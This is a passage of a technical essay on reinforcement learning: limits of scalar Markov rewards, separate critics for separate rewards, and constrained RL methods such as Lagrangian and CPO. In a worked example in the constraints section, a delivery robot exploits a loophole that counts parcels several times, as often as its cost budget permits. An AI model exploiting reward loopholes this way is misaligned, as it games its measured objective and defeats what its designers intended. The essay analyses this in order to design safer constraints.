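| Both households every day | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |

If the households can store food, the average matters and the coin toss is best. If the food spoils overnight, each day's delivery matters, and visiting both is best because the coin toss leaves one household hungry every day. *AETDICE* (2026) calls the first criterion the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. The two are equal whenever u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

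The example is therefore weaker evidence against scalar reward than it first appears. If averages matter, the weighted sum correctly rules out (4, 4), but it fails to single out the coin toss. With equal weights, the coin toss and supplying only one household both score 5, so an agent trained on the sum may let the other household starve.

If each day matters separately, a single number is enough. The designer can reward the drone every evening based on the household that received less. This reward is a scalar but not a weighted sum of the two original rewards, and it depends on everything the drone delivered that day.

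### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They assumed a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

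In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions, and it should choose a different action in each state. Picture two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and an agent that alternates between the rooms whatever it does. The value of each policy is the sum of what it earns in the first room and what it earns in the second, so:

V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right)

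Whatever the rewards, the two acceptable policies on the left-hand side have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones on the right, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones.

DeepMind (2021) gives a more natural example, a robot that may circle an obstacle in either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward doesn't include that information.

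One remedy is to add memory of the last lever pulled to the state, so that a Markov reward can favor switching. Another is to use two rewards, one counting left pulls and the other counting right pulls, and accept only policies that earn at least one of each per round trip. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a vector reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. A vector Markov reward can therefore express more than a scalar one, but in examples like this one, adding memory would also work.

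Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of them. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none, but it requires full knowledge of the environment. Even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for goal robustness, because a reward that is exactly right in training may not express the same task elsewhere.

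#### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to make one chosen deterministic policy the best. A designer can almost always do the latter by rewarding whatever that policy does. Even the drone's (4, 4) could be made optimal this way. Skalse and Abate chose the stricter standard because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

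By this standard, a Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the designer's ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. It can't rank policies by their score on their worst objective, give one objective strict priority over another, or maximise one while keeping another within a limit, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

The same holds for attitudes to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent such preferences, but Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward in general can't, at least with a discount factor of 0.5 or more. Suppose the utility of an episode is the square root of its total reward. Earning 9 adds 3 to the utility of an agent that has nothing, but only 1 if the agent already has 16, and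 a Markov reward has to be the same in both cases. Including the running total in the state would help here too. The homeostatic theory in the previous section does something similar, since the body's water level determines the value of the next drink.

Some instructions, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a known environment, a designer can penalise the states with no way back. But no single reward works in every environment, and neither does a vector of ordinary rewards, because the agent may go through the same events in two environments and receive the same rewards, even though it could have returned in only one of them.

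An earlier version of this work by Skalse and Abate was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That conclusion is fair if rewards must be Markov and must rank every policy, but several of the counterexamples no longer hold once the agent's state includes more of its past.

### The axioms behind a single number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for a scalar Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance determines the history. A suitable reward exists if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms:

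- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then an even chance of A or C is better than an even chance of B or C, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
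- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that event's discount factor. It can shrink the preference but never reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the average of some utility. These four axioms are enough for a scalar reward, because the designer can give the agent the change in utility at each step as its reward. That reward may depend on the whole history, but adding the fifth axiom makes it Markov. The two-room task violates the fifth axiom because which lever is better in the second room depends on the choice made in the first.

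*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes the agent's goal satisfies all five axioms, and should ask whether those axioms suit the goal. Other axioms may also be reasonable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which reviews these results, leaves a full exploration of alternatives to future work.

If averages matter, the drone's designer violates Independence. Supplying only the first household is as bad as supplying only the second, so Independence implies that a coin toss between them is equally bad. But the designer prefers the coin toss. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies Independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own coin tosses. An agent can then have a scalar reward and still prefer to randomise, but its expected reward no longer fully describes what it maximises.

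#### Strict priority

A strict priority violates only the Continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows this with an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. Suppose a robot can safely earn 10 or safely earn 3, and a disaster is worse than either. Continuity requires some gamble between 10 and the disaster to be exactly as good as a certain 3. But a gamble with any risk of disaster is worse than the certain 3, and one with no risk is better, so no gamble is equally good.

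Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences which satisfy the other three classical axioms still have a utility, but it may have to be a vector in which each entry matters only when the options tie on all earlier ones. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that collect rewards over time.

A limit on average damage also breaks Independence. Suppose the limit is 1 unit. Plan A earns 10 and does 2 units of damage, so the robot has to choose plan B, which earns 3 and does none. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle. Plan A then earns 5 and does 1 unit of damage on average, which is within the limit, while plan B earns only 1.5. The robot now prefers plan A, although the coin toss is the same for both plans. As a result, the best policy under such a limit may have to randomise, while under a strict priority there is always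 a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

Breaking Continuity may be a mistake. A robot with a strict priority on safety would give up any amount of useful work to make a one-in-a-billion risk slightly smaller. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon. They also accept that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

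A large weight can often replace a strict priority. *VSPO* (2026) proves that, with a finite number of options, a large enough weight on the first objective selects the same option as a strict priority. If the robot can safely earn 3 or earn 10 with a 1% risk of disaster, any penalty for disaster above 700 makes it choose the safe option, because (10 − 3)/0.01 = 700. But if it later finds a way to earn 10 with a 0.1% risk, the penalty has to exceed 7,000. No fixed weight is large enough for every option the robot might discover. Algorithms that follow the priority directly avoid this problem but have other difficulties.

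### Whether a vector only postpones the choice

An agent that receives several rewards still needs a way to settle conflicts between them. If its choices satisfy the four classical axioms, a single utility function describes them all. If the agent may choose between policies at random and only averages matter, every Pareto-optimal policy is best, or tied for best, under some weighted sum of the rewards. The drone's coin toss, for example, ties for best with equal weights. On this view, a vector reward only postpones the choice of weights.

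The argument extends to an agent that serves several people. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between any two options that give every member the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

One can resist this argument by denying Completeness. *Why Subagents?* models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Suppose the drone answers to a committee with one member for each household, and changes its policy only if the change leaves neither member worse off. If it starts at (10, 0), it refuses to switch to (0, 10) or (0, 11). If it starts at (0, 10), it refuses (10, 0) but accepts (0, 11). No single utility function explains these choices. The refusals to switch between (10,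 0) and (0, 10) would make those policies equally good, so (0, 11) would be better than (10, 0), yet the drone refuses that switch.

Yet nobody can trick this committee into a series of changes that leaves it worse off, because a member would object. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls the same argument about financial markets, which may be impossible to exploit even if they don't maximise any single utility.

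This makes the committee miss opportunities. If it starts at (4, 4), it refuses both (10, 0) and (0, 10), although both members would gain on average if they agreed in advance to choose between the two by tossing a coin. A committee that took every such opportunity would end up with a policy that maximises some weighted sum of the members' payoffs. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, but it has some reason to complete them.

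The better reply is that someone has to choose the weights, but not necessarily before training. A utility function that describes the finished agent's choices is little help to a designer who doesn't yet know which choices the agent should make.

Suppose the right weight on the first household is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and the designer will find out which only after training. If the drone has learned only to supply the first household, its utility will be 9 or 1, which averages 5. If it has learned to supply either one, the designer can choose the policy after finding out the weight, and the utility will be 9 in both cases. Waiting to choose therefore raises the expected utility by 4. There is no gain if the drone has to act before the designer finds out, or if it has learned only one policy and can't quickly compute another. Successor features, covered in a later section,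 are one way to compute a new policy quickly.

People may also disagree about the weights. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm to passengers and others. The engineers are probably not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how others use the car. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the system learn policies for many possible trade-offs. The people responsible would then choose among these policies, review the results and adjust. Separate rewards let people see what they disagree about, though they don't settle the disagreement.

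Priorities can also change or turn out to be missing. In another of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety separately from production might detect that it has never had to trade one against the other, and then ask for instructions or shut down. A system that tracks only a single total would get no such warning.

A single reward number can still work when the weights change if the current weights are part of the state, like the mouse's thirst. The agent could then learn what to do under each set of weights. But somebody still has to separately measure food for each household, or harm and travel time, to recompute that number.

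## Separate critics for separate rewards

If a designer measures food, harm and travel time separately, the most direct way to use the separate numbers is to train a critic on each. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described this design:

1. Split the reward into parts that add up to the whole.
2. Train one critic on each part. Critic i learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return of part i to expect from action a in situation s.
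3. For each available action, add up the critics' values.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

The designer can also weight each critic's values before adding them, much as the brain may weight separate values by current need.

Adding the critics' values works better than letting each part of the agent recommend an action. Suppose an agent can go left, straight on or right. The food critic scores these 10, 9 and 0, and the water critic scores them 0, 9 and 10. The food critic would recommend left and the water critic would recommend right. Neither would recommend straight on, although its total is 18 and the other two total only 10 each.

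### Ms. Pac-Man

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used separate critics to make learning easier. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The whole game has about 10⁷⁷ possible situations. But the value of one pellet depends mostly on where the player is, so a critic for that pellet only has to distinguish about a thousand.

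The agent had a separate value for every pellet, fruit and ghost. It scored 25,304 points from the game's usual start, compared with 6,673 for the best previously published learner and 15,693 for a human tester. From random starting points, it scored 23,770, compared with 2,251 and 15,375.

The result was striking in 2017, but the agent had a lot of help from the researchers, who extracted the position of each object from the screen, specified which reward belonged to which object, and set the penalty for ghosts by hand. A standard learner with the same object positions scored only 2,423 from the usual start, so the positions alone don't explain the result. But that learner had neither the matching of rewards to objects nor the hand-set penalty.

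A smaller experiment from the same group comes closer to isolating the effect of separate rewards. An agent had to collect five fruits, placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid. Two versions of the agent used the same network, but one learned from the total reward and the other from ten separate rewards, one per location. The version with separate rewards did clearly better. It improved further when each critic received only the agent's position and the state of its own fruit, while the same change to the network made the single-reward version worse.

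### The agent that waits for ever

The four steps don't specify what to assume about the agent's later actions when training each critic. In ordinary Q-learning, each critic estimates future reward as if the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that critic's own reward. When the critics rate different actions highest, these assumptions can't all be true.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong. An agent can take reward A, take reward B or wait. Taking either reward ends the episode. If each reward is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the critics learn these values:

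| Action | Critic for A | Critic for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Critic A's value for waiting is correct if the agent takes A on the next step, and critic B's is correct if it takes B. The agent can't do both, so waiting is worth at most 0.9. But waiting has the highest total, so the agent waits. The values are the same on the next step, so it waits again and never collects any reward. More training doesn't help, because each critic has already learned the values Q-learning is designed to produce.

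The agent can get stuck even when the two rewards are unequal. If B were worth only 0.8, waiting would still score 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62, more than either reward alone. The agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than either reward alone, which for equal rewards means any γ above 0.5.

An agent can get stuck even if taking a reward doesn't end the episode. Suppose an agent has a wall on one side and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, so it scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.36. Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall.

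A shorter time horizon can prevent this. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent won't get stuck if it can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). With four directions, that limit is one third. But at that limit, a reward that arrives in six steps counts for only 0.4% of its value, so distant rewards have almost no effect on what the agent does.

### Critics that judge the joint policy

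The waiting agent's critics each judge a different policy, so their total isn't what a single critic would learn. The remedy is for each critic to predict its own reward under the policy that the whole agent follows:

Qᵢ(s, a) moves towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest total in the next situation, s′. Russell and Zimdars did this with Sarsa, a learning rule that uses the action the agent actually takes next. They found that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy, while separate Q-learning does not.

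In the waiting example, each critic starts by valuing waiting at 0.9. Because the agent will wait again next, each critic lowers this value to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the critics make the full correction every time, the total for waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and finally 0.96. Taking a reward then scores higher than waiting, so the agent takes one, say A. Critic A then values waiting at 0.9 and critic B values it at 0, for a correct total of 0.9.

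But this remedy gives up much of what made Ms. Pac-Man manageable, because the critic for one pellet now needs information about all the other pellets and the ghosts to predict where the agent will go next. Laroche and colleagues prove that critics of this kind reach the best policy if each one receives the full state. If they receive only part of it, their values are not guaranteed to converge.

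Changing the weights also becomes harder. New weights change what the agent does, so predictions based on its old behaviour go out of date. Critics that each assume the best future for their own reward don't have this problem, although an agent that adds up their predictions may still get stuck.

Another option is to train every critic as if later actions will be random. All the critics then evaluate the same policy, so the agent doesn't overvalue waiting. Van Seijen and colleagues did this in Ms. Pac-Man. The drawback is that the agent becomes too cautious near danger. Someone walking at random would probably fall off a narrow bridge, so an agent with these critics avoids the bridge even if it could cross safely.

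Laroche and colleagues compared the options in Pac-Boy, a simpler maze with two randomly moving ghosts:

| What each critic assumes about later actions | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best for its own reward | 0.9 | Goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes close |
| Best for its own reward | 0.4 | Nearly optimal, but unstable when the rewards are noisy |
| Random | 0.9 | Collects fruit poorly near ghosts and rarely finishes |
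| Whatever the whole agent will do | 0.9 | Nearly optimal and copes with much more noise, but struggles with the last fruits |

The joint-policy critics received only part of the state here, and their values settled anyway. That is encouraging, but Pac-Boy is a small game.

Another of their experiments suggests why separate critics can do well even when the critics' assumptions are wrong. They trained networks on the correct values of 1,000 situations in a fruit-collecting task. The true value of a situation depends on the best route through all the fruits, while the separate values depend only on the distance to each fruit. An agent with perfect knowledge of the true values would collect fruit faster. But with so few examples, the networks learned the separate values much better and chose better moves with them. Some of the benefit of separate critics therefore comes from learning an approximation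 that is easier to learn than the true value.

### Four needs in a grid world

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested separate critics on a problem closer to the one an animal faces. Their agent lived in a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It could see the squares around it and sense its internal level of each resource, which slowly ran down. Its task was to keep every level at 5.

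One version of the agent had a single network. Its reward was the reduction in overall drive, calculated with Keramati and Gutkin's formula described earlier. The other version had four smaller networks, each with a reward for its own need, and added up their action values. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The four networks needed a much shorter period of random actions than the single network. Learning agents usually begin with such a period so that they don't settle on the first thing that works. The single network did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four networks matched or beat the best single network with almost no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each need takes the agent to places where the other networks can learn something. For example, an agent that goes to one corner for water also finds out how much food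 is there.

Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the experimenters fixed one of the levels at 20, a value new to both versions. The four small networks kept the other three levels near 5, but with the single network those levels moved away from 5 and didn't clearly recover. All four small networks also received the abnormal level as input, so a lack of exposure to it doesn't explain their stability.

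However, the two versions had different rewards as well as different networks. The single network's drive formula takes the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four distances. Normally, correcting another need that is 1 unit short, with the rest on target, earns a reward of 1. Once the fixed level is 15 units too high, the same correction earns

√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The change therefore removed almost all of the single network's reward for looking after its other needs, but left the separate rewards the same. A single network trained on the sum of the four separate rewards would be a fairer comparison, because the change would not affect its reward either.

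I think this result is better evidence about learning than about goal robustness. Both versions continued learning after the change, so the test measured how well they adapted, not whether they kept a goal they had already learned. The designers had also measured all four needs correctly, and no two needs always earned the same reward, unlike the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

A later study of the same design, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that separate networks also performed better in changing environments and as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to two learning advantages, better exploration and more efficient representation.

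### Explaining a choice by its parts

Separate critics can also help people understand why an agent did something. Imagine that Ms. Pac-Man turns away from one of the last pellets. A single critic would show only that going on scored −7 and turning back scored −5. Separate critics show where the difference comes from:

| Action | Pellets | Ghosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 6 | −13 | −7 |
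| Turn back | 5 | −10 | −5 |

Going on gains 1 from pellets and loses 3 to ghosts, so the ghosts account for the choice.

van Seijen and colleagues traced a real fault to this kind of imbalance. An early version of their agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. It often failed to finish a level, because the ghost values outweighed the few pellets that were left. As it learned more about ghosts, it avoided them even more. They fixed this by rescaling the combined values of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, and by changing the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10. In the example, going on would then score 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 and turning back would score 0 − 0.10 = −0.10.

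Rescaling can create the opposite problem by hiding how much is at stake. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is approaching a wall and can turn left, go straight on or turn right. After rescaling, the cleaning critic's scores for these actions are 1, 0.5 and 0, in that order, and the collision critic's are 0, 0.6 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives into the wall. A well-trained collision critic shouldn't give 0.6 to hitting a wall, but rescaling still makes an urgent choice count no more than a trivial one.

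To solve this, Tajmajer trains each network to predict how large its coming rewards or penalties will be, and uses that prediction as a weight. If the weights near the wall are 0.9 for collisions and 0.2 for cleaning, the totals become 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9, and the robot turns right. The owner can also set priorities after training, for example to make the robot more careful.

An explanation of this kind can describe a choice accurately and still be wrong about the world. The waiting agent's critics would show that it waits because they predict it will collect 0.9 from A and 0.9 from B, but it will collect neither. The critics also show nothing about harms that nobody measured.

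The explanation is even weaker for agents with a separate actor. The critics help train the actor, but the actor chooses the actions and may have learned something different, as it did in CoinRun.

### One actor and several critics in robots

Most recent work on separate critics uses agents of this type, especially walking robots. These robots must follow commands, stay upright, move smoothly and place their feet well. Some of the rewards come at every moment, while others come rarely. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to walk where there are few safe footholds, uses one critic for ordinary walking and another for the foothold reward. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses four critics and reports that learning to stand up was hard with only one. *PUMA* (2026) uses three critics for a four-legged robot that crosses obstacles.

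After each action, every critic produces an advantage, which is how much better or worse its own rewards turned out than it had predicted. The training program usually normalises each critic's advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. It then adds the critics' advantages for each action and uses the total to adjust the actor. The waiting failure doesn't arise because all the critics evaluate the same actor.

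When separate critics accurately evaluate the same actor, their estimates add up to the estimate of a single accurate critic for the summed reward. Any benefit over a single critic must therefore come from the separate critics being easier to train or from the way the program combines their advantages.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made one of the cleaner comparisons between one critic and two in *TactileStep*. They trained a humanoid robot with pressure-sensing insoles to step softly and put its weight on the whole foot, using one critic for continuous rewards and another for rewards that depend on occasional events, such as a landing. A single-critic version had the same reward terms and the same amount of training. In simulation, the robot with two critics landed more softly on all six kinds of terrain. Its peak force was 7% lower when stepping down from a platform and 45% lower when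 walking down stairs (321 newtons against 580). More of its foot also touched the ground on all four terrains where they measured this.

This is good evidence that two critics can help, but Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs. They also gave the two advantages slightly different weights, 1.1 and 0.9, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the number of critics.

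Comparisons between single and multiple critics are easy to get wrong. Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, trained a humanoid to reach for targets. While standing, it took an average of 6.5 simulation steps with two critics and 22.6 with one. But the test held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic version had learned to control them itself. When Yardımcı let it do so, its time fell to 8.3 steps, and the advantage of two critics shrank from 3.5 times to 1.3 times. The two versions also differed in their training tasks, reward weights and update rule, and each was trained only once, so Yardımcı doesn't attribute the remaining gap to the critics.

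Other studies support the idea that separate predictions are easier to learn. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on three rewards at once. Giving each reward its own small output on a shared network worked better than using one output for all three, and it improved every reward. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) is less direct evidence because it separated the critic's predictions by environment instead of by reward. In that study, making a single critic about five times larger did not produce the same gain as separate outputs. Completely separate networks learned much more slowly than separate outputs on a shared network, so it seems best to give each prediction its own output but share the rest of the network.

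#### What happens to the weights

Normalising each critic's advantages separately can change behaviour even if the critics are no more accurate. It is meant to solve a problem described in *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), a paper on teaching a four-legged robot to skateboard. With one critic, frequent rewards can outweigh rare ones. If the advantages for keeping to the right speed are typically about 10 and those for pushing off with a foot are about 1, the actor learns mostly about speed. Normalising them separately makes both about 1. *APEX* (2025) does this with one critic for the task and one for moving naturally, then weights the two equally.

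In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk while moving an arm, with separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of its steps. They multiplied all the walking rewards, or all the arm rewards, by 5 or 10. The robot with separate critics learned both tasks whatever the multiplier, while a robot with a single critic learned only the task with the larger rewards.

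Vijayan and colleagues present this as a way to avoid careful tuning of rewards, which it is for their purpose, but it follows almost directly from the normalising. Multiplying a group of rewards by 10 makes both its advantages and their spread 10 times larger, so dividing the advantages by their spread cancels the change.

They also report that the robot could trot on command, although it had practised only a slow walk. They attribute this to the separate critic for step timing, but don't report whether a robot with a single critic could do the same.

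The insensitivity to scale could mislead a designer who uses a penalty to prevent harm. If the penalty has its own critic and the program normalises the penalty's advantages, making the penalty ten times larger won't make the robot more careful. The designer has to change the weight applied after normalising. Normalising can also exaggerate trivial differences. When a robot has almost stopped doing harm, the spread of the harm advantages becomes very small, and dividing by it can make random fluctuations influence the actor as strongly as the task does.

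## Constraints and strict priorities between objectives

Setting a constraint can be easier than setting a penalty, because the designer has to decide how much harm to accept rather than how much reward would make up for each unit of harm. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may know that it should bump into people less than once a month without knowing how many extra deliveries would justify a bump.

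The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a separate cost signal and a budget, d. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the average return and J_C(π) is the average discounted total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

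Suppose a delivery robot has three policies and a budget of 1:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward − 3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rush | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| B: take care | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C: stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The budget rules out A, so B is best. B is also best under any fixed penalty between about 1.3 and 6 per unit of cost, such as 3.

Suppose the robot finds a loophole that raises A's reward to 50, perhaps because the system counts some parcels several times when the robot rushes. A's score under the fixed penalty rises to 50 − 12 = 38, so the robot rushes. No other fixed penalty would make B the best policy again, because A is best when the penalty is below 12.5 and C is best when it is above 12.5.

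The budget still rules out A, because a cost of 4 is too high whatever the reward. This is the main safety argument for constraints, but it applies only if using the loophole raises the measured cost. Even then, the best policy within the budget uses the loophole as often as the budget allows. If the robot rushes a quarter of the time and stays idle otherwise, its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 12.5, more than twice what B earns.

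Fixed penalties are also hard to set in practice. Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but the safe area was narrower than the circle. When the penalty for being outside the safe area was 1, the robot spent a great deal of time there, and when it was 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward.

### Learning the price of a violation

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. The agent maximises

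J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and after each update the training program changes the penalty weight λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this weight a "learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the delivery robot always switches at once to the best policy for the current λ. Without the loophole, it starts with A, which is 3 over budget, so λ rises to 3. The robot switches to B, which costs exactly 1, and λ stays at 3. With the loophole, λ never settles:

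| Update | λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | A | 4 | +3 each time |
| 6 to 8 | 15, 14, 13 | C | 0 | −1 each time |
| 9 | 12 | A | 4 | +3 |
| 10 to 12 | 15, 14, 13 | C | 0 | −1 each time |

From the fifth update on, the average cost is exactly 1, as the budget requires. But a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment has a one in four chance of getting a robot that always rushes.

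Real agents change their policies gradually, but their costs also swing up and down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why. Because λ adds up past violations, it keeps rising while the agent is over budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. λ peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, so the agent becomes too cautious. Then λ falls for too long and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues made λ also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it was changing. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

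It is unclear how general this improvement is. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the improved method and the ordinary Lagrangian one on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improved method is still very sensitive to its settings. Its own version estimates the drift in cost that λ does not cause and compensates for it. This version reduced violations by up to 74%. It starts with a budget close to the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually, so it deliberately allows some violations early on.

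A single λ constrains only the agent's total cost. To limit the cost in every state, some designers train a second network that sets a λ for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillation worse, and proposes an extra penalty that applies as soon as the agent exceeds a limit.

### Limiting violations at each update

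The Lagrangian method is designed to meet the budget by the end of training, which is too late for a robot that learns among people. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to meet it at every update. Before changing the policy, CPO uses recent experience to predict how much cost a new policy would incur. It then picks the change that most improves reward while keeping the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close enough to the old one for the prediction to be reliable. If the agent is so far over budget that no small change would fix it, CPO only reduces cost, regardless of reward.

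Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far over budget one update can take the agent:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, δ is how far the policy may move, and ε is the largest expected change in cost in any state when the new policy chooses actions instead of the old one. The guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the cost could exceed the budget by as much as 140.

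CPO did much better than this in experiments. In the simpler tasks, it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and costs rose faster than the method could raise λ. This is worrying for any agent that is still improving, because a penalty large enough to restrain it early in training may be too small once it becomes more capable.

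Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues mention one in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, but that they struggled to teach robot arms the task at all. Methods like CPO kept more of the reward but became less safe with more complex robots.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a newer guarantee that, with high probability, an agent that starts within its limit won't exceed it by more than a certain margin at any point in training. The margin shrinks as the agent collects more episodes per update, but not below a level set by any systematic error in its estimates. A designer who knows the margin can lower the limit by that amount to compensate. The guarantee weakens as the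 number of updates grows, and the paper acknowledges that the version used on real robots doesn't meet all the assumptions of the proof.

### Average cost and bad episodes

The delivery robot that rushes a quarter of the time meets its budget only on average. In every episode in which it rushes, the cost is four times the limit. If that matters, the designer can limit something other than the average. The choice changes which policy is best, assuming that the loophole still exists and each policy costs the same in every episode:

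| What must be at most 1 | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost | A in a quarter of episodes, otherwise C | 12.5 |
| The cost in at least 90% of episodes | A in a tenth of episodes, otherwise B | 10.4 |
| The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes | B | 6 |
| The cost in every episode | B | 6 |

The second row limits the probability of a violation. Mestres and colleagues use this kind of limit for collisions, where it matters whether a robot crashes at all during an episode. But the limit doesn't depend on how bad the violations are, so the robot in the second row would behave the same way if rushing cost 400.

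The constraint in the third row takes severity into account by limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution. Mahajan and Seymour point out that this takes more computation, because the agent has to learn about the whole range of outcomes and not just the average. It also needs a lot of experience, since only ten out of 1,000 episodes fall in the worst 1%.

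The method in *Saute RL* aims at the last row. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. The paper reports these results for a simulated car that has to reach a goal:

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
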